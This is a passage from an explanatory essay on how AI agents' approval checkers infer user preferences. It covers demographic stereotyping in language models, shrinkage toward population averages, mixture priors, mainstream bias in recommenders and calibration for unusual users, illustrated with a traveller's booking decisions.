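Knowing a traveller's age removes only the first part, so the standard deviation falls from $30 to about $28. A single reading of the traveller's own value, with a typical error of $60, would instead reduce it to about $27. The age label is therefore less informative than one very noisy answer from the person, even with a $20 gap between the age groups. Similarly, when Smith and colleagues compared ways to target supermarket discounts, purchase history added far more to profits than demographics did.

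Knowing a traveller's age group can still change the checker's decision. The nonrefundable ticket suits anyone who values a refund at less than the $50 the ticket saves. The checker estimates the chance of this at 63% for a traveller of unknown age, 76% for a younger traveller and 50% for an older one. If it approved only purchases with a chance above 70%, it would approve the ticket for every younger traveller and no older one, although the two groups overlap almost entirely in how much they value a refund.

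### Accuracy gained by moving towards the group

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, studied how seven language models use such labels. They used 55 questions and 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each model answered the questions first with no information about the respondent, and then with a profile that gave age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the model's answers and the respondent's own, averaged over respondents.

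A second measure, the *homogenization rate*, is the share of respondents for whom

$$\|m_u - c_g\| < \|h_u - c_g\|$$

Here $m_u$ stands for the model's answers for person $u$, $h_u$ for the person's own answers, and $c_g$ for the median answers of their demographic group. In words, the model's version of the person is more typical of the group than the person is. If another randomly chosen member of the group answered in place of the model, the rate would be about 50%, because the two people are equally likely to be the more typical one.

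In a third condition, the models saw a conversation about careers or investments instead of the profile. The table shows the average accuracy across the two topics.

| Model | Accuracy: no information | Accuracy: profile | Accuracy: conversation | Homogenization: profile | Homogenization: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 67% | 52% |
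| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69% | 47% |

The profile raised accuracy in five of the seven models, by 0.029 to 0.269, and the model with the lowest starting accuracy gained the most. With the profile, all five scored between 0.605 and 0.617, but Qwen2.5-7B had reached 0.599 with no information about anybody. Most of the 0.269 gain therefore seems to come from correcting a poor default rather than from information about how groups differ.

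The same five models had homogenization rates above 50%. When Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, the rates for the real groups were well above those for the shuffled groups on all six attributes. They conclude that the models became more accurate by treating people as more typical of their groups. Greater accuracy can't fully explain the homogenization, however, because the profile made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate and its homogenization rate was still 69%.

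A high rate isn't necessarily a fault. If a model knows only someone's group, its best guess is close to the group's typical answer, and a model that always gave exactly that answer would score nearly 100%. A low rate isn't necessarily good either. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate with the profile but was also the least accurate, probably because many of its answers were unlike anyone's. Five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups, which is better evidence of stereotyping in the critical sense, because sensible use of group averages wouldn't exaggerate them.

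Conversations lowered the homogenization rate in every model, from 66% to 44% on average. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact label makes a model retrieve a group prototype, whereas a conversation adds individual detail to the same facts. But the two models whose answers moved furthest from the group, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, became less accurate than they had been with no information. GPT-5 had written the users' side of these conversations from the demographic profiles, so the conversations contained no information about how a real respondent differed from their group.

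The researchers repeated the test on four models with 80 real conversations from the PRISM study, and three of the models gave answers further from the group's. The test measured only distance from the group, so it doesn't show whether the answers came closer to those of the people in the conversations. Studies that predict a person's later choices, such as DRACULA, are better evidence for relying on personal history.

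### Options the checker never sees

A profile can also affect which actions an agent proposes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, put 100 open-ended requests for advice to 13 models on behalf of 50 user personas. They pooled the options the models suggested, about 20 per request, and marked which would be useful to each persona. Averaged over the models, the answers included 81% of the useful options when the model had no information about the user, 55% when it could retrieve the user's past conversations, and 43% when it had a profile. The missing options varied with the persona's sex, age and physical health.

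The size of this effect is uncertain. A regression in the same paper estimates the reductions at only about 3 points for past conversations and 6 for profiles. The profiles also included preferences and emotional state, so demographics don't account for all of the narrowing.

A checker judges only the actions that the agent proposes, so it can't correct this kind of omission. If an agent never suggests a cycling holiday to a 70-year-old, that person's choice history will contain no cycling holidays, and the checker may later mistake the absence for a lack of interest.

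### Different signs of the same group

Even if a developer decides that group membership is worth using, a model's response depends heavily on which cue signals the group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using three models and 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice in which the right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. They signalled race or sex through a first name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation, and race also through African American dialect.

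For each request, the researchers measured how far the cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without the cue. When two different kinds of cue signalled the same racial group, the shifts had a correlation of about 0.66. When the same kind of cue signalled Black users in one case and white users in the other, the correlation was about 0.98. The shift therefore depended more on the kind of cue than on the racial group it signalled. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some cues and white users with others.

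Part of the 0.98 may have a trivial cause. The model received names, for example, in a bracketed note about the user, and the note itself may have changed the answers regardless of the name. Even so, a checker that read Ines's name might reach a different verdict from one that read her messages, and a developer who tested for bias using only names could miss that difference.

In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in eight models that accept speech. In one test, the models chose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations in situations where the speaker's age and sex were irrelevant. When the only clue to age was a synthetic voice, the choices were fairly balanced. When a text label also stated the speaker's age, stereotypical choices rose by 20.1 percentage points for elderly speakers and 9.2 for young ones.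 Labels for sex had smaller effects, 4.7 points for women and 3.4 for men.

The balance without labels doesn't mean that the models were fair. Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 88% of elderly speakers when asked, but seems to have made little use of this when choosing a continuation. It picked the stereotypical one 53% of the time with the voice alone and 85% with the label. The models also neglected the voice even when instructed to tailor a product recommendation to the speaker. They chose the men's version for a male voice only 51% of the time, although most could recognize a male voice. When the text stated the speaker's sex, they nearly always chose correctly.

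The models stereotyped about as much from a transcript as from the recording, so most of the stereotyping probably came from the underlying language model. An age field in a user's profile may therefore do more harm than the same information in a voice, even if a developer added the field only to improve accuracy.

### Group patterns without demographic fields

Removing the demographic fields doesn't stop a checker from sorting people into groups. Suppose that half of an agent's users are older and half younger. Of the older users, 80% refuse to share their phone number and 80% refuse to share their payslips. For the younger users both figures are 20%. Suppose also that, within each age group, the two decisions are unrelated. In the population as a whole they are still related, because 80% of the people who refuse to share a phone number are older:

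$$P(\text{refuse payslips} \mid \text{refused phone}) = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

For people who shared their phone number, the chance of refusing to share payslips is 32%. Collaborative filtering can learn this pattern from the table of decisions, even with no column for age. It then gives a younger user who refused to share a phone number a 68% chance of refusing to share payslips, because the first refusal makes the user's record look like an older person's. The true figure for younger users is 20%.

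The same table could also come from a population in which age plays no part and people differ in caution for other reasons. In that case the 68% would reflect something about the user personally. A developer couldn't tell from the table which explanation is right without also knowing the users' ages, so leaving age out of the data also makes the problem harder to detect.

Language models make comparable inferences from text. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the United States, without naming a party. The opinions covered guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They asked it eight questions on other subjects. The answers for the Republican-leaning persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and those for the Democratic-leaning one mentioned "democracy"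 and "global" more often. This happened whether the opinions were in the user's custom instructions or in ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. The study was small and compared the answers mostly by reading them, but it shows how a few recorded opinions can lead a model to assume a whole set of views that the person never expressed.

### The moral objection

Better data and better models could fix many of these faults. The moral objection to stereotyping would apply even to a checker without them:

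1. A checker ought to treat people as individuals.
2. A checker that infers a person's preference from their group membership doesn't treat them as an individual.
3. Therefore, such a checker wrongs the person, even when its prediction is right.

Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, discusses a case that makes this persuasive. In 1965 a Philadelphia lunch counter refused to serve customers who looked gay or didn't conform to gender norms, because the management considered them troublemakers. In leaflets, protesters asked for attention to how each person behaved. Beeghly points out that the protesters' complaint would stand even if these customers had been rowdier on average. The management could have thrown out the people who caused trouble.

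The obvious reply is that every prediction generalizes from other cases. *Differences That Make a Difference* calls profiling a universal feature of human thought and practice. Even a checker that consults only Ines's own bookings generalizes from past trips to the next one. In Beeghly's example, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket goes to someone in a uniform, expecting help. She judges a stranger by apparent group membership and wrongs nobody. If the second premise counts every inference from a group as a failure to treat someone as an individual, such failures are often harmless and the first premise is too strong. The argument needs a narrower account of what treating someone as an individual involves.

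### Evidence about this person

One candidate comes from the law of evidence. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagines a cab that weaves across the road at night and causes Mrs. Smith to crash. She couldn't see its colour, but six in ten of the cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab, so the probability that Red Cab was responsible is 0.6. A civil court requires only that a claim be more probable than not, yet most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay.

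The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The probability that it came from the first man's gun is 0.95, but convicting that man of murder on this basis still seems wrong.

Thomson suspects that people find the evidence in these cases inadequate because it lacks a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness's report that the cab looked red has such a connection, because the cab's being red would explain what the witness saw. The proportion of red cabs in town has no such connection to the crash. Since eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics, the value of this *individualized evidence* can't lie in a higher probability. Thomson admits that it is very hard to say what does make it valuable.

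Ines's two bookings are individualized evidence that she dislikes early flights, because such a dislike would explain both of them. They don't show whether she cares about refunds, just as Mrs. Smith's testimony shows that a cab caused the crash but not that the cab was red. When the checker gives Ines a 76% chance of accepting the nonrefundable ticket because four in five travellers are late risers, it makes the same kind of inference about her that the court would make about Red Cab.

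However, this test doesn't rule out all statistics or all information about groups. Thomson gives the example of an employer whose workforce has a very different racial composition from the local population. The figures suggest an intention to discriminate, which would explain both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant. Similarly, a wheelchair user's disability directly causes their need for a hotel without steps, so an agent that infers the need from the disability has individualized evidence. The second premise is therefore true of some inferences from groups and false of others. In the example of the phone numbers and payslips, a prediction based on the user's own caution would pass the test, but one based on mistaking a younger user for an older one would fail. A checker with only the table couldn't distinguish between the two.

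The stakes also differ, because a court would make Red Cab pay for somebody else's injury, while a checker acts for the person it makes predictions about and may well give them what they want. If its use of bare statistics wrongs that person, the reason must be how it treats them, since a correct prediction may leave them no worse off.

### Treating someone as an individual

*Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, by Munch and Knudsen, sets out and criticizes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account of treating someone as an individual. On his account, we do this if we consider whatever relevant information we can reasonably get, including statistics. Suppose a college's head of admissions barely reads an applicant's CV and rejects him because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. This fails the test because the CV is more informative about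 him. But a checker that has no information about Ines except her age, and no way to get more, passes if it uses her age and could fail if it ignores it.

Benjamin Eidelson objects that this turns a complaint about how one person relates to another into a general demand for care with evidence. A mechanic who overlooks half of the symptoms is careless too, but doesn't wrong the car. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson argues that the duty is to respect a morally important property of persons, explained in terms of autonomy, roughly the capacity to decide for oneself. Eidelson agrees that this doesn't require avoiding generalizations. On this view, the head of admissions goes wrong by treating the group's record as settling what the applicant will do, when that is up to the applicant.

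Eidelson's account gives a checker a reason besides accuracy to prefer a person's own choices to their demographics, because a choice history records how the person has used their capacity to choose. It also explains why blocking an action on the basis of age seems worse than asking the user about it, since a blocked user cannot depart from the pattern for their age group.

Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy fully explains what it means to treat people as individuals, because wrongly locking people up violates their autonomy without obviously disregarding their individuality. They propose that it means paying attention to people's agency, including the beliefs, desires and intentions behind their actions. A judgment based only on a social category such as race or sex fails this test, even if it is accurate. Beeghly finds that neither Lippert-Rasmussen's account nor Eidelson's can support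 a full theory of when stereotyping is wrong, but she keeps a smaller role for the objection that stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals.

None of these accounts fully supports the original argument. Inferring something about a person from their group can be permissible, but it can also be morally wrong even when the prediction is correct. Much depends on what else the checker could have found out and whether it gives the person any say.

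### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

Doctors face this problem when a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions. Usually a relative guesses what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler (2006), reviewed studies that compared such guesses with patients' own answers and found that 68% were right. *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients*, by Annette Rid and David Wendler (2014), proposed a statistical aid. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations, and a model would predict a patient's preference from characteristics such as age and sex.

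The case for such a predictor is strong if it is more accurate than relatives. Patients would be more likely to get the treatment they would have chosen, and relatives would carry less of the burden of deciding. Somebody has to decide in any case, and giving everyone the standard treatment relies on a cruder guess about what patients want.

Nathaniel Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the proposal to cases like Mrs. Smith's. The predictor would have evidence about what similar people choose, but no evidence produced by this patient's own values. Sharadin concludes that if bare statistics are a serious problem in court, they should worry us at the bedside too. Even if the comparison holds, a court that finds the evidence unsuitable can dismiss the claim, whereas doctors have no neutral option.

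In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) responded to criticism of this kind by proposing to train a language model further on material from the patient, such as their writing and earlier treatment decisions. This would come closer to meeting Thomson's test, because the values that shaped the patient's writing would also have shaped their choice of treatment.

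But this kind of personalization comes in degrees. The language model has already learned from other people's text, and if the patient left only a few emails, its answer may still come mostly from what other people wrote. Shrinkage expresses the degree as a weight. In the refund example, the population average still had two-thirds of the weight after two readings from Ines. An objection to deciding by other people's preferences would apply to most of that estimate, even though part of it is personal.

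### When the person can answer

The main argument for predicting a patient's preference is that the patient can't state it, whereas Ines can usually answer a message within minutes. If the checker approves the nonrefundable ticket because of her age, it makes a decision she could have made herself. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, her answer is relevant information within easy reach, and on Eidelson's, asking leaves the decision with her. The objection to relying on demographics is therefore much stronger here than in the hospital. Ines could reasonably object to the approval even if she would have bought the same ticket.

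The agent still doesn't have to ask about everything. People tire of questions, and few would feel wronged if an agent guessed which of two free seats they preferred. Some might prefer that the agent use group averages for such choices. If Ines tells her agent to book whatever people like her usually book, it carries out her decision by using those averages.

Demographic guesses are also easier to defend when they only influence what the agent suggests. Grundy only suggested books, and a reader could decline any of them and correct the assumption behind it. Using group membership to decide whom to ask can also be unfair. In the refund example, a checker that approved above 70% and asked the user below that would question every older traveller and no younger one. Older users would have more control over their purchases but also more interruptions, and some would find the difference patronizing.

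Some cases fall between the hospital case and an ordinary purchase. If a fare expires while Ines is asleep, a checker that waits for her answer will lose it. While she sleeps, she is in much the same position as the patient, except that the agent could have asked her the evening before what to do.

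## When the majority's preference overrides an unusual person's

An *override* is a verdict that follows the majority's preference when the person's own preference differs. A checker can produce one without using any group label. Overrides become likely whenever most people agree about an action and the person's record is too short to show that this person disagrees.

Suppose that after booking a trip, an agent proposes to add it to the traveller's shared family calendar. Nine in ten travellers find this useful and accept such proposals with probability 0.95. The other tenth prefer to keep their movements to themselves and accept with probability 0.10. The chance that a randomly chosen newcomer accepts is

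$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.865$$

A checker that approves the action for everyone is therefore right 86.5% of the time overall, but 95% of the time for the majority and 10% of the time for the minority. If it reports 86.5% confidence, it would pass a test of average calibration, which measures whether stated confidence matches how often predictions are right.

### What one refusal reveals

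If the checker's prior includes both groups, a single refusal changes its estimate a great deal, because refusals are common in the minority and rare in the majority:

$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{one refusal}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.90}{0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.67$$

After one refusal, there is a one-in-three chance that the person belongs to the majority and refused for a temporary reason, such as wanting to keep a trip a surprise. A second refusal raises the probability that the person belongs to the minority to 97%.

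Reacting quickly to a refusal makes predictions worse for members of the majority who have refused once. Suppose the checker predicts that everyone will do next time what they did the first time. Its accuracy rises from 10% to 82% for the minority and falls from 95% to 90.5% for the majority. Overall accuracy in this example rises from 86.5% to 89.7%. But of every thousand travellers, 45 belong to the majority and have refused once, and the checker now predicts that they will refuse something they nearly always want.

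A smaller minority is harder to protect because its members have to express their preference more often before the checker should infer it. If only one traveller in a hundred wanted privacy, one refusal would raise the probability that a traveller belonged to that group to just 15%, and two would raise it to 77%.

This assumes that the person gets a chance to refuse. If the checker approves the first calendar entry without asking and logs it as an acceptance, the estimated chance that this traveller belongs to the minority drops from 10% to about 1%. The logged acceptance is false evidence that the traveller agrees with the majority. A checker should keep its own approvals out of the choice history unless the person has confirmed them.

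### Mixture priors

The calculation above uses a *mixture prior*, which describes the population as several groups, each with its own typical preference and share of the people. A single bell-shaped prior is more common. We can compare the two by using a normal distribution over $V/s$ (the quantity that the logistic formula turns into a probability) with the same mean and standard deviation as the two groups combined.

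| The person's record | Chance of being in the minority | Next acceptance, mixture prior | Next acceptance, bell-shaped prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| no choices | 10% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| one refusal | 67% | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| two refusals | 97% | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| three refusals | over 99% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| one refusal, one acceptance | 17% | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The bell-shaped prior gives a higher chance of acceptance after three refusals in a row than the mixture does after one. The minority is one person in ten, but it lies three standard deviations below the mean, where a normal distribution puts only about one in 700. The model therefore attributes the refusals mostly to moderate reluctance, which no one in this population has. The mixture also recovers faster when a refusal turns out to be a fluke, as the last row shows.

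The mixture does better here because the example has two groups and the checker has been given their sizes and acceptance rates. In practice the checker has to learn them, and mixture priors did slightly worse than a single normal prior in both the mayonnaise and the yogurt studies. The gap was larger for PAL, the reward model that describes each person as a blend of a few learned prototypes. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that PAL predicted 61.5% of choices correctly on the PRISM conversations, while one reward function for everyone scored 64.4%. These users averaged only six conversations each, which is little data for learning prototypes. A mixture prior is most promising when people visibly split on a specific action, such as sharing a calendar, and the checker has repeated decisions about that action from many people.

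### Capping the pull towards the average

Another remedy limits how far shrinkage may move any one person's estimate, without specifying groups. In the standard example, from *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages (the share of attempts that produce a hit) of 18 baseball players after their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. Shrinking every player's average towards the group's cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale that makes the players' errors comparable.

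They had deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter. He began the season at .400, shrinkage reduced the prediction to .290, and he then hit .346. The shrunken prediction was .056 too low, a slightly larger error than the raw prediction, which was .054 too high. Shrinkage did the same kind of harm to the traveller who would pay $130 for a refund. In a simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, shrinkage improved the estimates for nine of ten quantities but nearly doubled the average squared error for the one outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04.

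A *limited-translation estimator* follows the shrunken estimate $\hat\theta_i$ only up to a fixed distance from the person's own record $x_i$. For someone above the average, it is

$$\hat\theta_i^{\,\text{capped}} = \max(\hat\theta_i,\; x_i - D\sigma)$$

and for someone below the average, it is the smaller of $\hat\theta_i$ and $x_i + D\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ is the typical error in the person's record, and the designer chooses $D$. With $D = 1$, the prediction for Clemente is .334 instead of about .29. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, this gives up only about 10% of the overall benefit of shrinkage in the baseball example.

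Efron and Morris also calculated that full shrinkage can make the expected squared error for the worst-placed player 4.6 times what it would be if the record were taken at face value. A cap on shrinkage that keeps 80% of the expected savings reduces this to 1.5 times. On the actual data, that cap raised the total error from 5.0 to about 5.8, while a looser cap lowered it to 4.5.

Both caps worsened the prediction for Munson, the player with the largest error. He hit .178 in his first 45 attempts and .316 afterwards. Full shrinkage predicted .244, but the caps predicted .233 and .218 because they kept the estimate closer to his early average, which bad luck had lowered. That average was closer to the group's than Clemente's was, but still far enough away for both caps to apply, since they limit shrinkage whether the distance comes from a real difference or from luck.

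The same idea can go into the shape of the prior. Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, point out that a normal prior moves everyone the same proportion of the way to the average. Widening the prior reduces the pull on ordinary players as much as on Clemente. A prior with heavy tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, allows for a few extreme people. Its pull grows with distance from the average at first and then fades, so the estimate for a very unusual person depends mostly on their own record. On the baseball data, the heavy-tailed prior raised the prediction for Clemente to .314 and reduced the total squared error by 5% compared with the normal prior. With 18 players that gain could easily be luck, but there was no sign that the heavy tails made the predictions worse overall.

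In the refund example, where two readings left two-thirds of the weight on the population average of $40, a cap with $D = 1$ would stop shrinkage from moving an estimate more than $42 from the person's own average. Ines's estimate would stay at $57, since shrinkage moved it only $33 from her average of $90. Someone whose readings averaged $130 would get an estimate of $88 instead of $70, which would change the checker's judgment of a nonrefundable ticket that saves $80. However, the cap is loosest when the record is shortest, and after a single reading it would allow a movement of $60.

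Unusual people can also make shrinkage less useful for everybody else. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that exceptional cases significantly reduce the overall benefit of the James–Stein method. They make the population look more spread out, so the method shrinks ordinary people's estimates less than it should. This gives a checker's developers a reason to treat unusual people separately, even if they care only about average accuracy.

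### Grey sheep and mainstream bias

Research on recommender systems shows how often this matters with real preferences. *Grey sheep* are users whose tastes partly agree and partly disagree with those of every group. In *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations*, Gras, Brun and Boyer (2017) studied 123,053 people who had rated films on the MovieLens website and classed the 6% with the most unusual ratings as grey sheep. Matrix factorization's predictions had a median error of 1.18 stars for the grey sheep and 0.78 for everyone else. The median for all users was 0.80, so the grey sheep barely affected it.

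They had rated 103 films each on average, and the researchers had already excluded anyone with fewer than 20 ratings, so their trouble was not a short history. More data about a person may not prevent an override if the model has learned mainly to describe other people. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) likewise found many very active people among the users with niche tastes in three other datasets.

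*Mainstream bias* is the wider tendency of systems to serve people better the more their tastes resemble everyone else's. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, divided 6,040 MovieLens users into fifths by their average similarity to all other users. They scored each list of 20 recommendations from 0 to 1 by how well it ranked films the person had rated. The most mainstream fifth scored 0.455 and the least mainstream 0.235. Some of this gap probably reflects how many films people had rated, because the similarity measure tends to be low for anyone who has rated few.

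Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, measured how much more popular recommended items were than the items people had chosen themselves. For the third of film viewers least interested in popular films, a neighbour-based method recommended films that were 64% more popular than those in their histories, compared with 20% for the third most interested. The method's average rating error differed much less between the two groups, at 0.80 stars for the first and 0.72 for the second. A system can therefore push people noticeably towards the majority's taste while its accuracy for them is only slightly worse.

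Part of the cause is how developers train these systems. Li (2023), in *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, explains that training for the best average accuracy favours the people who supply most of the data, since excellent results for them can outweigh bad results for a minority. Stopping training when average accuracy is highest can also be too early for the least mainstream users. In one of Pan and colleagues' training runs, accuracy for the most mainstream users peaked after about 60 passes through the data, while accuracy for the least mainstream took nearly 300 to peak.

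### Giving badly served people more weight

An obvious response is to give more weight in training to errors on people whom the model predicts badly. The benefits have been small. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, an existing method of this kind raised the score of the least mainstream fifth by 4% on the film data, 2% on Yelp reviews and 3% on music purchases. Overall scores changed by less than 1% in either direction. Gras and colleagues found no benefit. The error for grey sheep was lowest, at about 1.17 stars, when their ratings had the same weight as everyone else's. It rose to about 1.27 stars as their weight increased until other people's ratings no longer counted.

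Separate models for different kinds of people worked better. Pan and colleagues trained several models at once and combined them for each user according to how well each had predicted some of that user's held-back choices. They also gave more training weight to users whose predictions were still improving. The score for the least mainstream fifth of users rose by 17% on films, 13% on Yelp and 27% on music, and the overall score rose on all three. Gras and colleagues built a separate model for each of 300 grey sheep, using that person's ratings and those of the most similar ordinary users, which reduced the error for 72% of them. Both methods need a fairly long record to find the right model or neighbours for a person, so neither helps much with someone who has only two recorded choices.

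*Meta Reward Modeling*, which Cai and colleagues introduced in January 2026, aims to serve unusual people from short records. As in LoRe, a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of shared reward functions, in this case two. The method learns starting weights $w_0$ from many people and adapts them to person $i$ with a small step that reduces the prediction error on a few of their comparisons:

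$$w_i = w_0 - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(w_0)$$

The starting weights act as a population prior, and the small step keeps the result near them, which has much the same effect as shrinkage. Training then tests the adapted weights on the person's remaining comparisons and adjusts $w_0$ so that the next adaptation works better. To stop the majority from dominating this adjustment, the method multiplies each person's remaining error $L_i$ by

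$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L_i - \tau)/\gamma}}$$

where $\tau$ is set so that about half of the people have larger errors, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Someone whose error is 0.5 above $\tau$ gets a weight of 0.73, and someone 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

Cai and colleagues tested this on 1,287 people from PRISM, half of whom the model had not seen in training. The table shows the model's average accuracy for those new people, and its accuracy for the ones it predicted least accurately.

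| Version | Everyone | Worst half | Worst fifth | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 53.2% | 43.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra weight for hard cases | 64.5% | 52.7% | 43.5% | 37.2% |
| Without the learned starting point | 63.1% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 36.1% |

Giving extra weight to the hardest half of people raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the worst-served tenth and 0.4 points overall, about as much as the results varied between random splits of the data. The learned starting point, which is the better population prior, raised accuracy more for every group. Concentrating the weight on the hardest tenth instead lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the worst-served people.

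### Measuring the worst-served people

Luck, which explained part of the gap between the best- and worst-predicted people in Wu and colleagues' survey, could produce an accuracy of roughly 37.9% on its own. A figure worse than a coin toss suggests that the model systematically gets these people backwards, but each person had only about three conversations in the test data. If those yielded ten comparisons per person, and the model were exactly 65% accurate for everybody, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%. With 20 comparisons each, they would average 46%.

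Developers can rule out luck by picking out the worst-served people using one part of their records and measuring the model's accuracy for them on another part. If the gap disappears in the second part, it was due to luck. This requires enough data per person, so Li recommends a minimum number of interactions per user for such studies. The grey-sheep result is more trustworthy in this respect because Gras and colleagues chose the group by how unusual its ratings were, not by how badly the model had predicted them.

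At cold start, nobody has made enough choices for an individual accuracy score, but developers can pool decisions across people and report accuracy separately for those that went against the majority, much as CoPL did for contested pairs. In the calendar example, approving for everyone catches none of the refusals, while predicting from each person's first choice catches 62% of them. The two rules differ by only 3 points in overall accuracy. Where longer records exist, results for the worst-predicted fifth, like those Wu and colleagues gave for data permissions, show whether the errors fall repeatedly on the same people.

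### Unusual or merely inconsistent

One argument for relying on the average is that most unusual choices are noise. People press the wrong button, misread a request, or refuse on a bad day, and a checker that treats every refusal as a sign of an unusual preference will serve the majority worse. This argument is a good one when the record holds only one choice. It is why shrinkage works, and Munson's poor start shows how misleading a short record can be. When a preference is rare enough, as with the one traveller in a hundred, the best guess after a single refusal is still that the person belongs to the majority.

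The objection weakens quickly as choices accumulate, because noise doesn't repeat reliably. A traveller in the majority who has refused one calendar entry refuses the next with probability 0.05, and one in the minority does so with probability 0.90. A second refusal therefore raises the chance that the traveller belongs to the minority from 67% to 97%, while an acceptance lowers it to 17%. Evidence about Clemente also accumulated, over a longer period. Efron and Morris already knew from other seasons that he was exceptional, but the prediction used only 45 attempts.

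It takes longer to tell an unusual person from an inconsistent one. Gras and colleagues distinguish inconsistent people, whose own choices are noisy, from grey sheep, who are unusual compared with other people. Suppose some travellers accept or refuse calendar entries at random, with equal probability. Two refusals in a row are only about three times as likely from a privacy-minded traveller as from one of these, and four in a row are about ten times as likely. The two kinds of traveller need different treatment, because a standing refusal would suit the privacy-minded one but be wrong half of the time for the random one.

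Extra training weight may achieve so little because a large prediction error picks out both people with rare but stable tastes and people whose choices are random. Cai and colleagues describe their hard cases as users with "unique or inconsistent feedback", which includes both groups. A model can learn a rare but stable taste from enough examples, but giving more weight to random choices only teaches it to fit noise.

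Repeated choices add evidence only if they are independent. If a traveller refuses three calendar entries in one evening because all three belong to the same surprise trip, the refusals amount to one piece of evidence. Refusals on different trips, weeks apart, are much better evidence of a lasting preference.

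## False confidence when the record is short

A checker that counts three refusals from one surprise trip as three separate pieces of evidence makes a prediction that is both poor and overconfident. The overconfidence can do more harm than the poor prediction, because the estimated probability helps determine whether the checker asks the person. If it estimates a 95% chance that Ines would accept a purchase when the true chance is 60%, it probably won't ask her.

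### Right on average, wrong for one person

A checker can be well calibrated on average and still fail a minority, as the shared-calendar example showed. In the extreme case, nine in ten travellers always let an agent tell the hotel when they will arrive, and one in ten never does. A checker that estimates a 90% chance of consent for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but if it approves on that basis, it is wrong every time for the travellers who never consent. *On Individual Risk* (2014) makes the same point about a weather forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain in a place where it rains every other day. It calls overall calibration a weak requirement, useful mainly as a sanity check.

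LightGCN's confident predictions about data permissions showed a similar gap between people. One response is *group calibration*, which *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) defines as calibration on subsets of the data chosen in advance. This helps only if the subsets separate the people who differ. If one in ten travellers in both the older and younger groups always refuses and the rest always accept, predicting a 90% chance of acceptance for everyone is calibrated for both groups.

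Ideally, the probability would be right for each individual, but *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that no test on a finite dataset can verify this for a forecaster that doesn't randomize. With only one decision from each traveller, for instance, the hotel example looks the same as a population in which everyone accepts with probability 0.9, as happened with the like-minded and divided populations.

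Once travellers have made two decisions, a developer can select those who refused the first time and compare the checker's probabilities with their second decisions. The result is still an average over people, but it covers only those for whom a wrong approval is most likely.

### A prior that is too narrow

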